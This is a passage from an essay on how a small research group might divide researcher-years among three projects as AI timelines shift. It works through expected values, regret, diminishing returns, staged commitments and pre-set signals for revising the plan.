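If the middle scenario stays at 40%, Project 3 beats Project 2 only when the fast scenario's probability is above about 22%. A forecaster's estimate can cross that threshold within months. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster nearly doubles their estimate of the chance that AI R&D will be fully automated by the end of 2028, from around 15% to a bit below 30%, and describes these guesses as unstable. A group that relied on this forecaster would have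 switched its first choice from Project 2 to Project 3.

Minimising regret would avoid the switch, but for the bad reason that it ignores probabilities. The most the group could regret choosing Project 3 is 0.6, its shortfall against Project 1 in the slow scenario. The maximum regret is 0.7 for Project 2 and 1.3 for Project 1. The rule therefore picks Project 3, and would do so even if the fast scenario had a probability of only 1%.

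The calculation so far also assumes that the eighth researcher-year on a project is worth as much as the first. In practice the group would probably do the most useful parts early. Suppose instead that the value of a project grows with the square root of the effort, so that four times the work produces twice the value. The best division then gives each project effort in proportion to the square of its expected value. For Project 3, this is

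8 × 0.97² / (0.60² + 0.88² + 0.97²) = 3.6 researcher-years

Project 2 gets 3.0 and Project 1 gets 1.4. Here is how the division changes with the assumptions, keeping the middle scenario at 40%:

| Assumption | Project 1 | Project 2 | Project 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast 30%, slow 30% | 1.4 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Fast 50%, slow 10% | 0.6 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| Fast 10%, slow 50% | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Fast 30%, slow 30%, but returns diminish more slowly (value grows with effort to the power 0.8) | 0.4 | 2.9 | 4.7 |

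With square-root returns, the group doesn't need very accurate probabilities. If it used the division in the top row and the true probability of the fast scenario was 10% or 50%, it would lose less than 2% of the achievable value. If the original probabilities were right, an equal split among the three projects would lose only about 2%, while putting everyone on Project 3 would lose a third.

The estimate of 1.4 researcher-years for Project 1 is the least certain. The assumption of square-root returns overstates how productive the first few months are for a project that has nothing to show until it is nearly finished. The group could therefore spend a few weeks on the written specification for Project 1 now and save the rest of the time for the end of the grant.

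### Short stages and reversible commitments

The group could work in stages of about three months and reconsider the division after each one, instead of settling it for two years. Agents make this easier because they shorten each attempt. In *How LLMs could be used to make research better, rather than worse*, the machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel (2026) describes giving a model a basic description of some experiments. It wrote, debugged and launched them in fifteen minutes for less than a dollar, where he or a student would have needed a day or two. He also notes that researchers who have spent a year on a project understandably try to publish the results even when they are mediocre. Weak attempts are easier to drop when each takes weeks and several can run at once.

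Each stage should produce something useful even if the project stops there. Project 3 could start with twenty faulty experiments and a count of the errors the usual review catches. Project 2 could start with a draft standard applied to ten difficult cases. People could later give the standard and cases to AI systems as guidance, as *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* suggests for unfinished agendas.

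Between stages, the group should avoid commitments that are hard to undo. It can rent chips by the quarter instead of buying them, and hire people who can work on more than one project. Taking on a doctoral student is a much longer commitment, so the student's topic should make sense in at least two of the scenarios.

The group should also write down in advance what would make it change the plan:

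| Signal | What would count | Change to the plan |
|---|---|---|
| A sustained twofold acceleration | Outside estimates for at least two companies show AI progress at twice its earlier pace or more for six months | Move people to Project 3, shorten the stages, and deliver a simple version of the tests early |
| Independent experts accept agents' work | Experts accept several papers on open questions, and the developer discloses how many it submitted | Let agents draft and test standards for Project 2, while people choose between them |
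| Agents do long tasks reliably | Agents complete nine in ten of the group's own week-long tasks without help | Give agents the specification for Project 1, and stop paying people to run specified experiments |
| A lasting pause | Leading developers stop training stronger models for at least six months, with no date for resuming | Move some people to Project 2 and to slower work, such as training juniors, but keep testing the models already in use |

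None of these has clearly happened yet. METR's November report comes closest to the first, but it covers one company and can't show that the acceleration will last. The pauses so far have been short or limited to one company.

The thresholds are set high because weaker versions of the same signals can be misleading. A few acceptances would be even weaker evidence if AI floods conferences with mediocre papers, as Raffel expects.

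The absence of a signal is also evidence. Suppose the group thinks a sustained twofold acceleration would show up within a year with a probability of 80% in the fast scenario, 40% in the middle one and 10% in the slow one. If the acceleration shows up, the probability of the fast scenario rises from 30% to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.16 + 0.03), or 56%, and Project 3 is clearly the better choice, with an expected value of 1.24 against 0.87 for Project 2. If it doesn't, the probability of the fast scenario falls to 11% and Project 2 is the better choice, with an expected value of 0.88 against 0.77.

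The same numbers limit what the group should pay for flexibility. If it had to put everyone on one project, knowing the signal at the start would raise the expected value of a researcher-year from 0.97 to about 1.04, or 7%. Learning the signal halfway through the grant would raise it by only about 3%, because only the remaining work would benefit. The option to switch therefore justifies renting chips by the quarter if that costs slightly more than a long contract, but not if it costs much more.

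### How planning goes wrong

The most dramatic mistake is to abandon good work because of one forecast. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) describes recording a video about why many experts expected AGI later than they had a year before. Opinion was already shifting again by the time he published it, and evidence of acceleration has accumulated since. In October 2025, Karpathy called AI agents "slop". Two months later, he called them "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession". A doctoral student who changed topic after each of these shifts would never finish anything. It is safer to move a few months of effort between projects. In the invented example, the change in the Redwood forecast would move about 0.9 researcher-years to Project 3.

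A plan that takes no account of AI assumes the slow scenario, so other planners, who ignore the forecasts because forecasters keep changing their minds, are in effect making a forecast of their own. Ord compares them to a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and carries on as before because the experts also consider it credible that it won't. In the example, assuming the slow scenario would lead the group to put everyone on Project 1, which has the lowest expected value. With square-root returns, the group would get less than half the value of the best division.

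A less obvious mistake is to make a reasonable plan and never revise it. Many grants call for a report once a year, but by Anthropic's own count, the share of the company's research led by Claude rose from less than 1% to 26% in six months. A group that checked its assumptions only when it wrote its annual report could spend most of a year on experiments that agents had learned to run.

Reviews can also take up too much time. If all four researchers spend one day a quarter on the plan, they will use 32 working days over the grant, or about 2% of their time. Half a day every week would take 10%, which is more than the group in the example could gain from knowing the signal at the start. Ord likewise advises people who take long timelines seriously to spend less time following daily AI news. Between reviews, one member could watch for the four signals while the others continue their research.
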